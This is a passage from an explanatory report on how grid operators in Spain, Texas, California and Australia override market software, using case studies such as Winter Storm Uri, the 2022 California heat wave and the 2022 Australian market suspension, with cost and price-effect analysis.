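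When the day-ahead market selects solar farms in southern Spain and leaves a nearby gas plant off, Red Eléctrica may find that voltage there would be too high. It can then schedule the gas plant at its minimum output. The gas plant is paid its own offer price, while the solar farms and other plants in the day-ahead market all receive the market price.

In October 2025, a temporary rule change let Red Eléctrica publish the corrected schedule later, so that it would contain a complete solution and leave fewer changes to make in real time, according to the official gazette, BOE (2025). Red Eléctrica had reported sudden voltage swings, which it linked to abrupt changes in scheduled output, particularly from renewable plants, and to the time other generators took to respond.

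In January 2026, the Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), said that, according to Red Eléctrica, the swings recorded in September had lessened after the temporary changes, with no increase in cost detected so far. Red Eléctrica had itself asked for the changes. The regulator also told Red Eléctrica to examine the grid's condition openly and propose further measures.

### The blackout and reinforced operation

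On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage rose out of control. The Spanish government's inquiry, published that June, found that fewer synchronous plants were scheduled to control voltage that day than on any earlier day of the year. One plant had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. The inquiry also found that several of the running plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

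These two findings point to different remedies. If Red Eléctrica scheduled too few plants, it should commit more. If the scheduled plants absorbed too little reactive power, better enforcement might have helped more than another commitment. A plant that should absorb 75 MVAr but absorbs only 25 provides a third of the expected voltage support, although it still counts as one plant in the schedule.

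Red Eléctrica stresses the second explanation. Its parent company, Redeia (2026), told shareholders that a European expert panel had confirmed that Red Eléctrica "did not fail". This is the company's own summary of the panel's conclusions, and it doesn't settle whether a more cautious schedule would have prevented the blackout.

After the blackout, Red Eléctrica began keeping more synchronous plants running to control voltage, a practice it calls reinforced operation. Most of the additional plants burn gas. Redeia said in 2026 that the practice would continue until approved measures were in place and it was more certain that generators were following the rules.

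Red Eléctrica's president, Beatriz Corredor, said in a speech later in 2025 that the extra cost since the blackout had reached €317 million, Ara reported. She said the money went to owners of gas plants that had been required to control voltage since 2000.

The total cost of technical restrictions is much larger. It nearly tripled before the blackout, from €724 million in 2021 to €2,057 million in 2024, and reached €3,347 million in 2025, according to Red Eléctrica (2026). Corredor's figure equals about 9% of the 2025 total and a quarter of that year's increase. It does not cover the whole year, so the full-year share was probably higher, but in July 2026 Red Eléctrica still described reinforced operation as a minor part of the 2025 cost.

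The energy involved rose by 47% in 2025 and its cost by 63%, so the average cost per megawatt-hour rose by about 11%. Red Eléctrica blames much of the expense on generators' offers, which averaged €165 per megawatt-hour, compared with €65 in the day-ahead market. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because these plants stayed off at the market price and have to recover the cost of starting. But an owner who knows that its plant is the only one able to control voltage in the area can also ask for more than its costs, and the average price alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

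PwC's *El coste de la Operación Reforzada* (2026) attributes the growing need for synchronous plants to renewable capacity growing faster than demand. According to a finding published in May 2026, stronger power flows from south to north had required more gas plants than the grid plan for 2021 to 2026 had identified (BOE, 2026). The government therefore approved more equipment to control voltage and dampen oscillations, which are repeated swings in power flow between regions. The ministry responsible, MITECO, expects the equipment to save €440 million to €460 million a year. At €165 per megawatt-hour, saving that much would mean replacing about 2.7 million megawatt-hours of gas-fired and other output.

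Renewable plants can also control voltage if their inverters have the right settings. By July 2026, plants totaling 26 GW were following Red Eléctrica's voltage instructions, including 11 GW of renewables, cogeneration and waste plants. Only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied and qualified. Revised rules raised the payment for this service in June, so more owners now have a reason to provide voltage control when they aren't selling energy.

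### Frequency, reasons and transparency

| Place | Main local needs | Scale of intervention | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Local reserves; high voltage; voltage recovery | New York City reserves: 108 of 273 days in 2025 | Hours by zone, costs by utility, and the monitor's test of need |
| MISO | Voltage; overloaded lines | 700 MW started in one emergency, some of it early | Monthly federal list with size, zone and reason |
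| South Australia | System strength; very low demand | Low demand: directions on six days in late 2025 | Notices that can name the plant and give the reason |
| Spain | Voltage; oscillations; overloaded lines | All technical restrictions: €3,347 million in 2025 | Yearly cost, with only an estimate for reinforced operation |

Spain appears to intervene far more than the others. Dividing €3,347 million by €165 per megawatt-hour gives roughly 20 million megawatt-hours, about 25 times the energy that California supplied through exceptional dispatch in 2025. Much of the difference comes from when each system accounts for network limits. If a full line keeps plant A's power from reaching the city, software in New York or California can move production to plant B before it publishes a schedule. In Spain, the market may schedule A first, and replacing it with B then counts as a technical restriction.

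New York's figures are also incomplete. The federal list covers commitments made after the day-ahead market, so it may omit plants that a utility requested beforehand. NYISO's monthly report includes the hours of those earlier requests but leaves out commitments that the software makes for local reliability during the day-ahead run. A count of all plants running for local reasons therefore requires both sources and would still miss some.

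South Australia's notices are the easiest to connect to a particular plant. They can include the battery's name, the date and the condition that led AEMO to act, whereas the American federal lists need not include the plant's name. New York's monitor tests whether each commitment met a specific need, while the Spanish and Australian figures record what the system operator ordered, without a comparable test of need. New York's high share of unverified commitments therefore doesn't show that its operators are less careful than those in Spain or Australia.

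## Case reports from emergencies

Reviews of emergencies describe manual control in more detail than monthly logs do, often giving the time of each decision, the body that made it and the software result it replaced. The longest dispute from the February 2021 emergency in Texas was over a decision about the price of electricity rather than plant output.

### Texas, February 2021: a price entered by hand

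Winter Storm Uri reached Texas over the weekend of 14 February. Demand rose sharply, and almost half of the state's generating equipment froze and went offline. Early on Monday 15 February, ERCOT reached the highest level of its emergency scale and ordered blackouts. The Texas grid should run at 60 hertz and can operate at 59.4 hertz for up to nine minutes. It spent just over four minutes at or below that level, as the state's chief justice recounts in a later ruling (Hecht (2024), in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC*).

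ERCOT's operators could order the blackouts on their own authority, but when ERCOT saw a problem with prices, it went to its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

A formula in ERCOT's software raises the price as reserves shrink. The cap was then $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the commission used the same figure for the value customers place on avoiding a blackout, so the price should have been at the cap during the blackouts. At times that day it was only about $1,200. ERCOT had to hold some energy in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed that the formula was lowering the price because of those reserves, as it would if the blackouts had ended.

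The three-plant market shows how this can happen. Suppose plant C has frozen, customers want 700 MW, and plants A and B can produce 600 MW. Operators cut off 150 MW of demand, so A and B supply 550 MW and keep 50 MW in reserve. The software leaves the disconnected 150 MW out of its calculation. With 550 MW of demand and some spare capacity, as there might be on an ordinary day, it sets the price at B's $40.

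The commission held an emergency meeting that evening and ordered ERCOT to account for "firm load that is being shed" in its prices, citing a statute that gives the commission "complete authority" over ERCOT. The first order also required ERCOT to correct past prices, but the commission withdrew that part the next day. ERCOT complied by typing a value into the formula, which pushed the price to $9,000.

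The commission hoped the higher price would bring out any remaining supply and persuade large industrial users to cut demand. It is hard to say how much difference the price made. Frozen plants could not respond to it, and the blackouts had already brought demand down to what the grid could supply.

### Thirty-three more hours at the cap

ERCOT cancelled the last of the blackout instructions at 23:55 on 17 February, but it held the price at $9,000 until 09:00 on 19 February. ERCOT's market monitor, Potomac Economics (2021), told the commission that the order had required ERCOT to stop holding the price there as soon as the blackouts ended. ERCOT had instead announced that it would remain in an emergency state until the morning of the 19th. The order's wording supports the monitor's reading, because it refers to demand "being shed" and no demand was being shed after 23:55.

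In a study for the power company Vistra, London Economics International estimated that prices under the normal rules would have averaged less than $1,000 by 18 February. Vistra had an interest in a low estimate because its subsidiary Luminant was challenging the price orders in court. But the monitor also found that ERCOT had a surplus of running plants whose offers were well below $9,000, which supports a low estimate.

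The monitor calculated that ERCOT overpriced energy by $16 billion during the extra hours. Buyers lost less than that because many of them owned plants or had bought power in advance at a fixed price. For example, if a retailer's customers use 100 megawatt-hours and the price is $9,000 per megawatt-hour instead of $1,000, the overpricing totals $800,000. But if the retailer has contracts for 90 of those megawatt-hours, it pays the excess on only 10, or $80,000.

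After offsetting such positions within each company, the monitor found that its proposed corrections would change ERCOT's settlements by $5.1 billion, of which real-time energy accounted for $3.2 billion. Another $1 billion had gone to plants for energy they did not produce and nobody needed. ERCOT was still dispatching plants according to their offers, so many of them were running below full output while the price was $9,000. If plant B offers power at $40 and runs 100 MW below its maximum, it misses $8,960 of profit per megawatt each hour. ERCOT's rules required it to pay the plant that lost profit, which comes to $896,000 an hour.

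The remaining $900 million came from a separate error. ERCOT had priced some reserves above $9,000, so they cost more than the energy they were meant to back up.

On 5 March, the commission refused to recalculate the prices. Its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, said that companies had made decisions based on them and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg", Watson (2021) reported for S&P Global. He also warned that more money was at stake than ERCOT's settlements, because many companies had hedged through futures contracts tied to ERCOT's prices. Those contracts were due to settle at 16:00 that day. If the commission lowered the prices afterwards, a city utility that had hedged sensibly could go bankrupt.

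The monitor partly accepted this argument. On 11 March it acknowledged that many futures had settled at the inflated prices and that changing the energy price would now have more unintended effects. It asked the commission to correct at least the two smaller amounts. These were arguably more harmful despite their size, because a company could not protect itself against them even by contracting for all the energy its customers needed.

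The monitor also understood why plant owners might have taken ERCOT's announcement as an instruction to stay on. If the commission lowered the energy price and owners then failed to cover their running costs, the monitor would not have opposed paying them, as under the guarantee that comes with a reliability commitment.

### The 2024 ruling

Luminant, which both buys and sells power, said it lost a net $1 billion from buying electricity at $9,000. In 2023, a Texas appeals court agreed with the company that the commission had exceeded its authority, because state law leaves prices to competition. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision on 14 June 2024.

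Hecht reasoned that the same law requires a reliable grid and calls for competition to set prices only "to the greatest extent feasible", so it is the commission's job to decide when competition has to give way. The court also excused the commission's failure to file the orders for publication in the state register, which is required for emergency rules. The commission had posted the orders online at once, ERCOT had emailed a notice about them, and they would have expired before the register published them.

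The ruling settles who could order the price change, but the court declined to consider whether the orders were necessary, or whether the higher price or the earlier blackouts had saved the grid. Luminant had challenged the orders themselves, so the ruling that they were lawful does not establish that ERCOT followed them correctly after 23:55 on 17 February.

Texas has since changed the rules for such decisions. Since September 2023, the commission has generally needed a formal case, a rule or a written order adopted by majority vote to direct ERCOT to take an official action. It can give verbal directions in an emergency, but must define in advance what counts as one. The price cap is now $5,000.

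### California, 6 September 2022: batteries that sold too early

On the seventh day of a ten-day heat wave, demand in the California ISO's area reached a record 52,061 MW. The ISO ordered no rotating blackouts that day, but its batteries had much less energy left for the evening than on the surrounding days. *September Heatwave Analysis* (Bautista Alderete, 2022), a presentation by the ISO's director of market analysis, describes them as "depleted too early in the day".

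CAISO's market monitor found in the *Special Report on Battery Storage* (2023) that batteries contracted to be available began discharging between 13:00 and 14:00 on 6 September. In the month before the heat wave, they had usually begun after 18:00.

The software discharged the batteries because the program that sets output every five minutes covers only about the next hour, so it did not account for the evening. *Summer 2022 Heatwave Discussion* (Bautista Alderete, 2022) gives the ISO's explanation that afternoon prices were above the batteries' offers throughout that window, so selling immediately looked like the cheapest solution.

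Owners could not fully correct for this through their offers. Energy prices could reach $2,000 that day, but owners could not offer their batteries' energy for more than $1,000. Suppose an owner expects a price of $1,800 at 19:00, and the price at 14:00 is $1,200. The owner would like to ask for $1,800 and wait, but can ask for only $1,000, so the battery sells at 14:00.

Two other features of the software made the shortage of stored energy worse. A fault prevented batteries from charging if they had offered to pay more than $150 per megawatt-hour, so the owners who most wanted to charge could not. Batteries correcting small frequency changes also ran down faster than the program had projected. The ISO's slides also list a third factor, automatic limits on market power that lowered some batteries' offers enough for the batteries to be dispatched. This factor is less certain, because the monitor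 found that the limits very rarely changed battery output over 2022 as a whole.

The ISO had an automatic safeguard. When the day-ahead market cannot meet forecast demand, the software can require batteries to keep a minimum charge for critical hours that operators choose, in this case 18:00 to 21:00. The requirement made no difference in most of the intervals when it applied, and it did not stop the early sales on 6 September.

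### What the manual orders saved

NBC Bay Area reported from the ISO's data that at about 16:30, the ISO told four battery suppliers with a combined capacity of 330 MW to stop selling. By then the fleet had sold about 30% of the energy it could store. Operators issued 26 more such orders over the next two days.

The published figures put a rough upper limit on how much energy the four orders saved. If all four suppliers would otherwise have sold at full power from 16:30 until the critical hours began at 18:00, the orders kept back

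330 MW × 1.5 hours = 495 MWh

The fleet could store about 13,600 MWh, so it had already sold roughly 4,100 MWh. The orders therefore kept at most about an eighth of that amount in storage.

The ISO raised its emergency level at 16:00 and again at 17:17, and a text alert at 17:45 asked people to use less electricity. Demand then fell by about 2,000 MW, according to Cal Advocates (2022), the state's advocate for utility customers. The ISO estimates that conservation and programmes that pay customers to use less cut demand by up to 1,500 MW. Even the lower estimate is more than four times the capacity of the batteries that operators held back.

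Over the whole heat wave, 64% of the manual schedules for batteries were set to 0 MW, which told the battery to keep its charge. Many of the others were orders to charge, which operators used largely to get around the $150 fault by scheduling manually what the software would have scheduled if it had worked properly.

### The other interventions that day

Operators ordered many other plants to run. The table shows some of the entries for 6 September in CAISO's *Exceptional Dispatch Report* (2022). Each row combines instructions that share a reason, area and direction.

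| Logged reason | Area | Time | Instructed output | Total energy | Counted as exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramping capacity | Big Creek–Ventura | 12:00–14:00 | 401 MW | 35 MWh | Under 1 MWh |
| Other reliability requirement | Los Angeles Basin | 15:00–21:00 | 97–675 MW | 1,858 MWh | 38 MWh |
| Other reliability requirement | Southern California, no local area given | 15:00–21:00 | 250 MW | 285 MWh | 281 MWh |
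| Load forecast uncertainty | Bay Area | 18:20–22:00 | 816 MW | 1,551 MWh | 66 MWh |
| Load forecast uncertainty | Fresno | 18:30–19:05 | 386 MW | 107 MWh | 0 MWh |

In most rows, the instruction looks far larger than its effect. The Bay Area entry reaches 816 MW, but the ISO counted only 4% of the energy as exceptional. It classed the rest as minimum output or in-sequence energy, most of which the software would probably have bought anyway because prices were so high. The order mainly assured operators that the plants would be available.

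Some of the orders were also partly planned. The log lists up to 675 MW for the Los Angeles Basin every afternoon from 2 to 7 September. On 1 September, the ISO had already asked the US Department of Energy for an emergency order under section 202(c), citing a forecast shortage (Federal Register (2022)).

Operators also intervened in exports. The hour-ahead software scheduled cuts to high-priority exports, and the ISO blocked those cuts before the schedules went out. An unintended interaction between market rules also let low-priority exports through during the most critical hours. Together, these errors effectively reversed part of the intended priority order, and the ISO's intervention corrected only the first.

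Load adjustments may have helped to drain the batteries that operators later ordered to stop selling. Bautista Alderete reports that operators' additions to the demand figures raised prices, reduced exports and brought in more power from neighbouring areas, and that batteries ran down early because prices were high. The presentation does not connect the two findings, but the additions may have contributed if they raised prices in the early afternoon. The link is less certain because they most clearly affected the 15-minute market, while the five-minute run sets final output.

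Electricity cost $375 million on 6 September, compared with a daily average of about $110 million that month.

### Who was at fault, and the new rules for holding charge

In its review, the ISO credited the outcome to new power supplies, state emergency programmes, coordination with other agencies and conservation, with help from imports and recent market changes (CAISO). It listed three things to improve: the test of whether each area has enough capacity, the priority of exports, and the scheduling of batteries. All three concern software. The ISO was reviewing its own control room, and its list does not include the timing of operators' decisions.

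Tyson Siegele, an analyst for a ratepayer group, told NBC Bay Area that the ISO could have avoided the scramble by acting earlier. Alex Morris, who headed the battery owners' trade body, replied that the batteries had responded to very high prices and that the system had met the challenge. Morris's members were paid those prices, but he had a point, because energy sold at 15:00 also met demand on a record day, and holding it back would have required more power from elsewhere at that hour.

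An order to hold charge cost the battery's owner money because the ISO's rules provided no payment for zero output. The electricity supplier MCE complained that batteries received almost no compensation for missed sales (FERC (2023)).

In an order of 1 June 2023, FERC (2023) accepted a new payment for batteries based on what they could have earned. Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh and could sell all of it at 17:00 for $1,500/MWh. An operator orders it to wait until 19:00, when the price turns out to be $1,200/MWh. The battery earns $120,000 instead of $150,000, and the payment should cover roughly the $30,000 difference. Calculating the payment is much more complicated than paying a gas plant for its fuel, because it requires estimating the battery's best possible schedule for the rest of the day.

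Operators can now also tell a battery to hold a given number of megawatt-hours until a set time, instead of setting its output to zero and keeping track of the time themselves. The ISO filed notice of the effective date in November 2023 (CAISO's *Energy storage enhancements* (2021)). Because the new tools were not ready for that summer, FERC had let the ISO keep the automatic minimum-charge rule beyond its original two-year limit.

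These changes made manual control more precise and fairer to owners but did not remove the reason for it. *Performance of Batteries in CAISO During the 2022 Heat Wave* (Bautista Alderete, June 2023) still listed the short look-ahead and the $1,000 limit on battery offers among the problems to solve.

### Australia, June 2022: directions until the market stopped

Australia's eastern and southern market went further than Texas or California and stopped using its normal prices. In early June 2022, coal plants were out of service, fuel was expensive and the weather was cold. Australian rules at the time capped prices at A$300 per megawatt-hour once the previous week's prices added up to more than a set threshold. Queensland passed the threshold on 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed on 13 June.

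That was too low for many plants. With gas at A$40 per gigajoule, a plant that burns 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour spends A$400 per megawatt-hour on fuel alone. Its owner could run it at a loss and apply for compensation afterwards, or withdraw the offer and wait for a direction from AEMO. Many owners withdrew capacity, and the software then forecast shortages even though some of the withdrawn plants could run.

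AEMO made up for the missing offers by issuing directions to generators, a power it also uses routinely to keep South Australia's grid secure. By 14 June it was directing about 5,000 MW of generation. At 14:05 the next day it suspended the spot market in all five regions, saying that it could no longer run the market or the grid reliably in this way. AEMO restored normal pricing in stages from 23 June and formally ended the suspension on 24 June.

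During the suspension, prices came from a schedule based on recent weeks, and plant owners whose costs exceeded these prices could claim compensation. AEMO still used software to help dispatch plants, but it stopped trying to combine market offers with a growing number of separate orders, each of which changed what the remaining plants needed to do.

Owners could claim compensation throughout, so the low cap alone did not force them to lose money. But waiting for a direction was often safer for them than running voluntarily and claiming afterwards, and it left operators with less information and less time. Regulators later doubled the cap to A$600.

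### How interventions accumulate, and how rare these days are

In Texas and Australia, one intervention helped to create the need for another. The Texas blackouts distorted the result of the price formula, which was then overridden, and the Australian price cap drove out offers that operators then had to replace by issuing directions. It is plausible but unproven that load adjustments in California led to high prices, which in turn led to empty batteries. Monthly counts would record each of these actions but not the links between them.

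Emergencies are a poor guide to how much operators usually intervene. In California, exceptional dispatch fell from 154,315 MWh in August 2022 to 133,396 MWh in September, the month of the heat wave, and planned transmission outages were still one of the main reasons operators used it (CAISO). January 2026 had more than either month. The September figure excludes the orders to hold charge, which were among the most important decisions of the heat wave, but a reader who knew only about 6 September would probably still expect it to be unusually high.

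Reviews also mostly cover the days when manual control was under the most strain. If an operator spots the same battery problem at noon and fixes it with two phone calls, there may be no emergency to review.

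## Costs of intervention in payments and market prices

Suppose an operator starts plant C to support voltage in the three-plant market, where demand is 500 MW for one hour and the price is $40 per megawatt-hour. C costs $9,000 to start and run at its 100 MW minimum, but it earns only $4,000 from selling that output. The system operator pays the owner the remaining $5,000 as uplift, which is the direct cost of the intervention.

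In this case, the uplift equals the increase in production costs. A and B could have met demand for $14,000. With C on, B produces 100 MW less, which saves $4,000, but C's own cost brings the total to $19,000. The price stays at $40 because B still has spare capacity.

Now suppose demand turns out to be 650 MW. Without C, the market is 50 MW short, operators have to cut off some customers, and shortage pricing raises the price to the cap. The table uses the current Texas cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

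| | 500 MW, C off | 500 MW, C on | 650 MW, C off | 650 MW, C on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | $40 | $40 | $5,000 | $40 |
| Payments for energy | $20,000 | $20,000 | $3,000,000 | $26,000 |
| Uplift | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Production cost | $14,000 | $19,000 | $18,000 | $25,000 |
| Demand cut off | 0 MW | 0 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |

Uplift is $5,000 at both levels of demand, so it does not reflect the price effect. At 650 MW, the order to start C reduces payments for energy by almost $3 million. Very little of that is a saving for society as a whole, because it is mostly money that buyers would otherwise have paid to the owners of A and B. Production costs rise by $7,000, and customers get 50 megawatt-hours that they would otherwise have gone without.

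### Uplift payments in the United States

CAISO's market monitor estimates that exceptional dispatch cost California $8.4 million more in 2025 than market prices covered. That is about 0.1% of the $8.45 billion wholesale cost of electricity, or roughly four cents for each megawatt-hour that customers used. Plants that operators started or kept running received $6.2 million of it because they did not earn back their costs in the market. The other $2.2 million covered the gap between the market price and the higher offers of plants that operators told to produce more.

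The total cost fell by 4% from 2024, even though exceptional dispatch energy rose by about 15%. Most of the additional energy came from plants whose offers were below the market price, so it required no extra payment.

CAISO paid plants $137 million in total uplift in 2025, or 1.6% of the wholesale cost. Gas plants received 88% of the uplift. Payments related to residual unit commitment were $47.4 million, up 72% from 2024, but operators were probably not the main cause of the increase. Their additions to the day-ahead requirement shrank while the automatic adjustment for virtual supply almost doubled, so the operators' share of the two adjustments combined fell from 61% in 2024 to about 31% in 2025.

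Real-time load adjustments can also lead to uplift. If an operator adds 150 MW to the demand figure and the software starts plant C, any uplift paid to C is included in the real-time total of $55.7 million. That total also includes payments to plants that the market started without operator intervention.

Figures from other American markets are harder to compare because they cover different payments and periods.

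| Market and payment | Period | Amount | Connection to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, exceptional dispatch | 2025 | $8.4 million | Direct |
| California, residual unit commitment | 2025 | $47.4 million | Partial; an automatic adjustment was larger |
| New York, plants committed for high voltage | April–June 2025 | $2.0 million | Direct, often at a utility's request |
| MISO, real-time guarantee payments | Summer 2025 | $9.6 million | Partial; covers commitments for all reasons |
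| Texas, all uplift | 2024 | $573 million | Mostly unrelated |

The Texas figure looks so large because Potomac Economics defines uplift more broadly. Its definition includes ERCOT's administrative fee, payments to customers for cutting demand in emergencies, and costs from differences between the day-ahead and real-time models of the grid. Those differences alone added $161 million in 2024.

Some interventions create costs other than uplift payments to plants. When New York's operators reduced the limit on imports from PJM, the resulting congestion shortfalls came to $26 million. California's real-time congestion offsets, a similar kind of charge, totaled $199 million in 2025, but that total does not separate the amount caused by operators lowering limits from the amount caused by line failures.

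### Who pays, and when plants pay money back

Utilities and retailers pay most uplift and recover it from their customers. If a system operator spreads C's $5,000 over all 500 megawatt-hours of demand, each megawatt-hour costs $10 more. If it charges only the area with the voltage problem, which uses 50 megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour there costs $100 more. Charging only that area assigns the cost to the place that needed the intervention, but customers there may be unable to do anything about the voltage.

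In Texas, ERCOT can take back some or all of the surplus a plant earns under a reliability commitment, a charge known as a clawback. If the price is $150/MWh while C runs at 100 MW for an hour, C earns $15,000, which is $6,000 more than it cost to run, and ERCOT can take back up to $6,000. The reasoning is that ERCOT guaranteed C's costs, so the owner took no risk by running it.

Owners could avoid the clawback by giving up the guarantee, so they had a reason to wait for an order and then choose whichever arrangement looked more profitable. ERCOT's board approved the market monitor's proposal to remove this choice, but ERCOT had not finished implementing it by May 2025. A separate change to the clawback rules took effect in March 2024.

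### Plants that know they are needed

If C is the only plant that can support voltage in its area, its owner faces no competition and could ask for $50,000 to start and run for an hour. Operators would then have to either pay $46,000 in uplift or leave the voltage too low. Market rules therefore limit what such a plant can charge, a practice called bid mitigation.

In California, a plant's offer to start and run at minimum output can be at most 25% above the ISO's estimate of its costs. If the estimate for C is $9,000, the owner can ask for $11,250. C still earns $4,000 from the market, so the uplift rises from $5,000 to as much as $7,250, an increase of up to 45%.

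For output above the minimum, whether the limit applies depends on why the operator gave the instruction. It applies, for example, if C is relieving a transmission constraint that too few suppliers can relieve, or if the operator is raising C's output so that it can respond faster later. It also applies to instructions that keep certain plants in the Sacramento Delta within environmental limits. The reason the operator records can affect how much the owner may charge, so recording it carelessly could cost customers money even if the instruction was right.

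In 2025, the energy from exceptional dispatches priced above the market rose by about 175% where these limits applied and fell by about 50% where they did not. The limits therefore covered a larger share of these dispatches than before, which may help explain why the cost of the dispatches stayed small.

Texas caps offers in local areas where transmission limits leave few suppliers. Across the whole market, at least one supplier was pivotal in 63% of hours in 2024 and in about 90% of high-demand hours, meaning that ERCOT could not have met demand without that supplier's plants. Potomac Economics found little evidence that suppliers took advantage of this, but recommended considering system-wide limits because some large suppliers had not agreed to voluntary ones.

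A cap can also be too low, and plant owners may then withdraw their offers. In June 2022, many owners in Australia's market did so and waited for AEMO to direct their plants to run.

### Lower prices and the incentive to build

Market monitors worry more about how operators' out-of-market actions affect prices than about uplift. These actions interfere with the price signals that guide investment, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report*.

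Suppose a company is considering a 100 MW plant that must earn $8 million a year on top of its running costs. It expects 16 hours of shortage a year at about $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which would bring in the $8 million. If operators start plants like C and prevent eight of those hours, the new plant falls $4 million a year short. The uplift for those eight hours might be only $40,000, even if C needed a separate start for each one. The company may then decide not to build, which would leave operators with less capacity and more reason to intervene.

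This argument matters more in Texas than in California because Texas relies heavily on high prices during shortages to pay for new plants. California's utilities pay plants in advance to be available. The state's market monitor estimates that without those payments, a typical new combined-cycle gas plant would have earned between $3 and $20 per kilowatt of capacity in 2025 after running costs, well below its fixed costs.

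Shortage pricing has almost disappeared in Texas. The formula that raises prices when reserves run low added an average of $7.46 per megawatt-hour in 2021, $0.25 in 2024 and $0.02 in 2025, according to McDonald. It raised prices in only 57 hours of 2025. The total cost of electricity, including reserves and fees, rose by 13.8% that year, although natural gas prices rose by 61%.

A surplus of supply should also lower prices, and these averages don't separate that effect from the one McDonald attributes to ERCOT's excess reserves, so they don't show that operators held prices down. ERCOT is also concerned about investment. Among the points on which ERCOT disagrees with the monitor, Collins lists the possibility that lower earnings in 2025 will threaten the future supply of plants.

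### The Texas price floor and price adder

One of two ERCOT rules meant to keep reliability commitments from lowering prices requires a committed plant to offer its energy at $250 per megawatt-hour or more, even if the energy costs less to produce. For example, if demand is 720 MW and plants A and B produce 300 MW each, plant C, which is committed for reliability, produces the remaining 120 MW. The price is then $250 per megawatt-hour instead of the $70 that C would have offered without the rule.

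The floor has no effect when demand is 650 MW. C runs at its 100 MW minimum whatever its offer, B supplies the next megawatt-hour, and the price stays at $40.

Under the other rule, ERCOT estimates what the price would have been without the commitment and adds the difference, known as the reliability deployment price adder. In the 650 MW example, the adder could raise the price to $5,000. A and B would earn as much as in a shortage, and the clawback could keep C from making a huge profit on an order that carried no risk. Investors would see that the market had been short of plants. But buyers would pay $3.25 million for energy, at a shortage price, even though no shortage occurred.

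In practice, the adder has usually been small.

| Year | Hours when the adder applied | Average over all hours, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 161 | $0.01 |
| 2021 | 891 | $70.52 |
| 2022 | 1,664 | $2.18 |
| 2023 | 813 | $1.03 |
| 2024 | 837 | $0.24 |

The 2021 figure includes Winter Storm Uri. In 2024, Texans used about 462 million megawatt-hours, so the adder's average of $0.24 per megawatt-hour comes to about $111 million if all that energy is valued at real-time prices. This is roughly how much ERCOT thought its actions would have lowered the value of energy that year without the adder. The adder also corrects for demand cuts that customers are paid to make in emergencies. ERCOT made no such cuts in 2024, but cuts on 6 September 2023 helped push the adder above $1,000 for several intervals.

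The price correction can also be too large. After an emergency cut in summer, ERCOT's formula allowed four and a half hours for customers to return to normal, but they took about three, so the adder stayed too high for too long. ERCOT approved a fix in June 2020 but still had not put it into effect five years later.

Some out-of-market actions raise prices. ERCOT pays certain plants to keep backup fuel on site. When it ordered them to use that fuel, it stopped counting their capacity in the reserves that determine the shortage price. The price could then rise even though the plants were still available.

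### Higher evening prices in California

California's operators can also raise prices by adding to the demand figure. Suppose actual demand is 590 MW, which A and B can meet at a price of $40, and an operator adds 150 MW in the 15-minute run only. The software starts C, schedules it for 140 MW, and sets the price at $70. In the 5-minute run, which uses actual demand, C drops to 100 MW and B to 190 MW, and the price returns to $40.

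A plant receives the 15-minute price for the output scheduled in the 15-minute run and buys back any reduction at the 5-minute price. B therefore sells 300 megawatt-hours for $21,000 and buys back 110 for $4,400. It keeps $16,600 for producing 190 megawatt-hours, or about $87 per megawatt-hour. C ends up with $8,200, so it needs only $800 in uplift.

The addition raises payments to the three plants from $23,600 to $46,600, including C's uplift. Uplift accounts for only $800 of the $23,000 increase. The example exaggerates the effect on a real market, because California's buyers purchase most of their energy a day ahead and real-time prices apply only to later changes.

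CAISO's monitor found a gap between 15-minute and 5-minute prices on evenings in 2025, when operators added far more in the 15-minute run. The gap did not last all day, and across the western market, 15-minute prices averaged about $34 for the year and 5-minute prices about $35.

### The Texas contingency reserve

The largest estimate of the cost of manual control to a market concerns capacity that operators did not release. In June 2023, ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, a reserve that had to be able to raise supply within ten minutes. Once a plant had sold this reserve, the dispatch software could not use that part of its capacity until operators released it by hand.

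In *IMM Concerns with the AS Methodology and Recommended Improvements*, Bivens (2023), then director of the independent market monitor, explained that ERCOT had made fast reserves a separate product but kept buying the same amount of the broader product that had included them. In the busiest hours of June, ERCOT's purchases of reserves on running plants and other fast resources rose from 2,800 MW to 5,331 MW. Bivens argued that no new threat to reliability justified the increase.

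The three-plant market shows why this affected prices. With C off, A and B can together produce 600 MW, and demand is 540 MW. If ERCOT holds back 100 MW of B's capacity, the software can use only 500 MW. It calculates a shortage of 40 MW and raises the price to the cap, although the plants could meet demand with 60 MW to spare. If an operator releases 40 MW or more, the software can meet demand and the price returns to $40.

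Leaving the reserve in place requires no manual instruction, and it may cause no uplift because the high price gives plants plenty of revenue. A count of manual instructions would therefore miss the most expensive decision in the example.

To estimate the effect, Bivens's team rebuilt the real-time market's supply curve from plants' offers between 10 June and 31 August 2023. It held generation constant and calculated the cost of energy with different shares of the reserve available to the software. If ERCOT had already released more than the share being tested, the team used the actual release.

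| Share of reserve released | Estimated reduction in energy cost |
|---|---|
| 25% | $4.8 billion |
| 50% | $8.0 billion |
| 75% | $9.5 billion |
| 100% | $10.8 billion |

Releasing the first quarter of the reserve accounts for almost half of the total reduction, because a small release is often enough to end a shortage. At the 50% level, about three-quarters of the effect came in August. In a separate run, the team held back only enough to match earlier purchases of a slower type of reserve, and the reduction was $8.5 billion. Bivens concluded that the policy had probably raised the value of real-time energy by about $8 billion in under three months.

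The simulation left out transmission congestion and limits on how quickly plants can change output, so released capacity could help anywhere and at once in the model. This probably overstates the savings. But holding back plants also made congestion harder to relieve, as Bivens found on 10 July, and the estimate leaves out that cost. The simulation also assumed that owners would have made the same offers under a different policy.

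Potomac Economics later estimated the excess cost at more than $12 billion for 2023 and almost $1 billion for 2024, after a milder summer and a large increase in solar and battery capacity. Its *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (2024) attributes about $91 million of the 2024 cost to three days of Winter Storm Heather in January, most of it on 16 January.

### ERCOT's objections

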